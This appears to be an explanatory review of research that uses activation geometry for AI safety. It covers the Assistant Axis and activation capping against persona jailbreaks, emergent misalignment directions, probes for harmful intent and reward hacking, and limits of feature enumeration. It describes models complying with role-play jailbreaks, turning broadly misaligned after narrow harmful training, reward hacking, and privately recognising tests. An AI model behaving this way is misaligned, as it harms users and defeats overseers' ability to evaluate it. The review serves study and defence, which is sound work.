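The safety experiments used only one direction from the map. This direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the average for the default assistant minus the average of the fully played roles. It was similar to the first principal component and worked equally well for changing behaviour. The paper recommends the subtraction because the first component might mean something else in another model. The map helped the researchers notice the direction, which can be used without the map.

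### Drifting away from the assistant

To see whether models leave their default character by themselves, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The researchers then tested whether this movement predicts harmful behaviour. They began conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, and followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful requests. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance. One reason is that the axis measures only how far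 a role is from the assistant. An angel and a demon lie about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

Answers near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful ones, so the measurement is more useful for showing that harm is unlikely than for predicting it. But this applies only to harm in which a user openly asks for something dangerous. A model that gave subtly bad advice while acting as a helpful assistant might not move along the axis at all.

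Lu and colleagues describe one model's return to its usual character as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", but their other results give this idea little support. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer (R² of 0.10). They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. However, successive messages are usually about the same subject, so it is hard to separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones. A better test would be to send the same series of messages after very different openings and check whether the model's positions converge.

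### Keeping the model within bounds

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to change the models' behaviour. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, tell the model to play a character who would comply. These produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis made the jailbreaks much less effective. Steering them strongly the other way often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style.

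Constant steering changes every answer, including harmless ones. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far:

h ← h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v

Here *h* is the activation vector, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along that axis. If τ is 5, the formula moves an activation at 3 to 5 without changing it in any other direction, and leaves an activation at 7 unchanged. The researchers set τ close to the assistant's average position and applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

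Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 jailbreak prompts, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. This largely passes the third of the four tests, changing behaviour predictably, because the researchers knew what should change and checked that other abilities did not decline. The exact figure may be optimistic, since they chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these tests. In separate conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a simulated user's delusion about AI consciousness.

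Capping keeps the model's activations on one side of a flat boundary. Manifold steering makes much more use of shape, but its published tests did not involve harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues doubt that a linear direction captures everything about the assistant, and they think some of its character may be in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations. They did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length.

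### Where does bad training spread?

Researchers have also used activation space to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several such models. The directions were very similar even when the training data differed, which suggested a common mechanism.

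Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict, before training a model on harmful data, which questions it would then answer harmfully. They averaged the original model's activations on the prompts in a harmful data set, such as bad medical advice, to find the centre of the data. They then measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from this centre. After the training, a language model scored the trained model's answers to those prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

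Prompts that had been closer to the centre of the harmful data tended to get worse answers. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. Before the harmful training it was −0.07, so the prompts close to the centre had shown little tendency to get worse answers from the original models.

This is a forecast, and it bears directly on the first test, anticipating failure on new inputs. It is less precise than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers worked. For three of the four data sets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the harmful data, so distance may partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. The first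 test also requires a method to beat indicators that are easier to compute. Li and colleagues left for future work a comparison with some other measures of closeness to training data, such as how predictable the text is to the model.

Their simple geometric measurement treats a whole data set as one point and ignores its width and shape, but it led them to question whether different data sets produce a common misalignment direction. The data sets that Soligo and colleagues had found to produce similar directions lay close together in activation space, while insecure code lay much further away. In the model Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

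A developer who assumes that removing one direction corrects every kind of misalignment could make a model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is different from adopting an evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, the correlation between distance and score was close to zero on average, but it varied widely between models. It was 0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, and the Olmo figure is almost the same as after harmful training. The comparison shows that emergent misalignment and an evil persona can differ, but it is weak evidence that they always do.

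### Small changes to the question

Distance did not predict how harmful the answers were when Li and colleagues made small changes to the same question. They took eight questions and either added a few random tokens at the end or rephrased them. The random tokens hardly changed the meaning, but the average harmfulness of the answers to a single question could vary by more than 50 points. The table shows how well three measurements predicted these differences. The correlation with harmfulness would be strongly negative for a useful distance and strongly positive for a useful direction.

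| Model and harmful training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Rephrasing | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Rephrasing | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
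| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Rephrasing | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction in the last column was the most reliable. The researchers found it by using ridge regression to predict the harmfulness scores of the 822 original prompts from the original model's activations. This requires someone to do the harmful training and score the results first, so it can't give advance warning. It is also a single direction, so the improvement came from adding labels, not from a more detailed description of shape.

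Two other studies show why results from such directions need careful interpretation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) averages the differences between 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, then uses the resulting direction to trace the components that contribute to it. The paper cautions that the direction may also reflect the content or style of the answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) derives a pair of directions from a model's activations before and after narrow harmful training. Steering with them caused broad misalignment, which at first increased with steering strength. Beyond a certain strength, measured misalignment fell as the model's output degenerated, so a lower score did not necessarily mean a safer model.

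### Simple probes beat feature dictionaries

Single directions have done best on the second test, detecting a particular hidden property. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well linear probes and sparse autoencoders detect when a user wants to do harm. They thought that sparse autoencoders might work better on unfamiliar prompts. If an autoencoder's dictionary contains the concepts that a model really uses, a detector built from a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

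They trained the detectors on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks added. Some of the harmless prompts only looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The final test used different prompt sources, jailbreaks and disguises from those in training.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. A detector based on one entry in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training examples. A detector based on about 20 entries could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, so part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded relevant information.

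The dictionary did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the researchers' data. Its entries showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could uncover such problems about as well.

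Smith and colleagues gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders after this and similar results elsewhere. They also doubted that a model has a single set of "true concepts" to find. Their experiment shows that someone who can label examples of a danger may not need a detailed explanation to detect it. It does not show that population geometry is a better alternative to sparse autoencoders, because the method that performed best used neither geometry nor dynamics.

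Other detectors have similar strengths. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a company's account of its own method, reports that probes on activations can detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The reasoning-error detector that combined location with changes between layers used more of a model's path, but it performed worse than the model's own probabilities on some tests.

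The Jacobian, a tool from the dynamical methods, has helped detect unnamed properties. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text into a linear map that turns middle-layer activations into readable concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping the activations into clusters and calculating a separate Jacobian for each. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, mostly because it could exclude clusters that gave poor readings. They present this as an early result. The lens uses local linear approximation, as fixed-point analysis does, but it doesn't look for fixed points or follow a state over time.

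### The plan to list every feature

A detector for one danger can't meet the fourth test, which is to support a claim that nothing dangerous was missed. Enumerative safety is a plan to support such a claim by listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger.

The plan needs a complete inventory of separate parts. Every harmful behaviour must depend on at least one feature, the dictionary must contain that feature, and its label must be right. If a model had 20 dangerous features and a dictionary independently had a 95 per cent chance of containing each one, the chance of it containing all 20 would be only about 36 per cent.

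Existing dictionaries may be much less complete than that. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. At that rate, a dictionary would find about two of the 20 dangerous features on average. Nobody can calculate this figure for a real language model, because nobody knows its true features or whether it has a definite set of them.

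*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, describes features in Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, deception, power-seeking and other worrying subjects, and shows that changing them alters the model's output. It cautions that the existence of these features is little evidence of how dangerous the model is. For example, a model needs some representation of deception to recognise a fraudulent email. The danger depends on when the features become active and what the rest of the network does with them, so a satisfactory analysis would probably also require studying circuits.

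A list of manifolds would have the same difficulty as a list of features, since it too would have to be complete. It would also miss any harmful tendency that exists only in how the weights respond to ordinary features.

### What could replace the list?

One alternative is to describe a region of activation space where a model has been tested thoroughly and keep the model inside it. Activation capping does this along one direction. But to claim that nothing was missed, researchers would have to show that dangerous behaviour always takes the model outside the region. The persona studies are far from showing this, because their components leave most of the variance in ordinary conversation unexplained.

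One method translates activations into ordinary language, which has no fixed list of concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its output did not mention this. They confirmed these cases with other methods, which is important because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions. The method also describes only the activations it is given, so it can't rule out a behaviour that appears on untested inputs.

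A developer can also combine several incomplete arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the models in question were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. It does not rely on a complete inventory of features. Several moderately strong arguments can together make a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken its case.

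Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned away from complete decomposition as its main aim. Lindsey explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what matters. It has therefore become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team also needs to investigate the causes of bad behaviour that has already happened, and it has started new work on how models think at different levels of abstraction, which could include population methods. The team based its decision on what seems useful within about 18 months, so the change is not evidence that a full explanation is impossible.

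### When nobody knows what to look for

The main obstacle to using geometry for safety is that most geometric studies begin with a variable the analyst already knows. Lu and colleagues, for example, could map personas because they had a list of roles. Analysts may not know to look for a dangerous property. It may also be so rare that no test prompt triggers it, as with a backdoor, or so weakly represented that a plot of the main components leaves it out. In principle, a network could compute with it in a form that looks like noise, as in homomorphic encryption.

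Some warning signs can be detected without a list of the concepts a network uses. Chou and colleagues used the geometry of familiar image classes to predict performance on unfamiliar ones without first identifying any features. If developers could use similar measurements to tell that a language model was likely to fail in a new situation, they could test it more thoroughly before they understood the cause.

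The strongest evidence for this reply still comes from image classifiers, where the results were mixed. The distances Li and colleagues measured partly extend the idea to language models, because they predict where the effects of training will be strongest without naming any features. But the researchers already knew their training data was harmful. For a data set nobody suspected, the same distances might show which answers would change most, but not whether the change would be for the worse.
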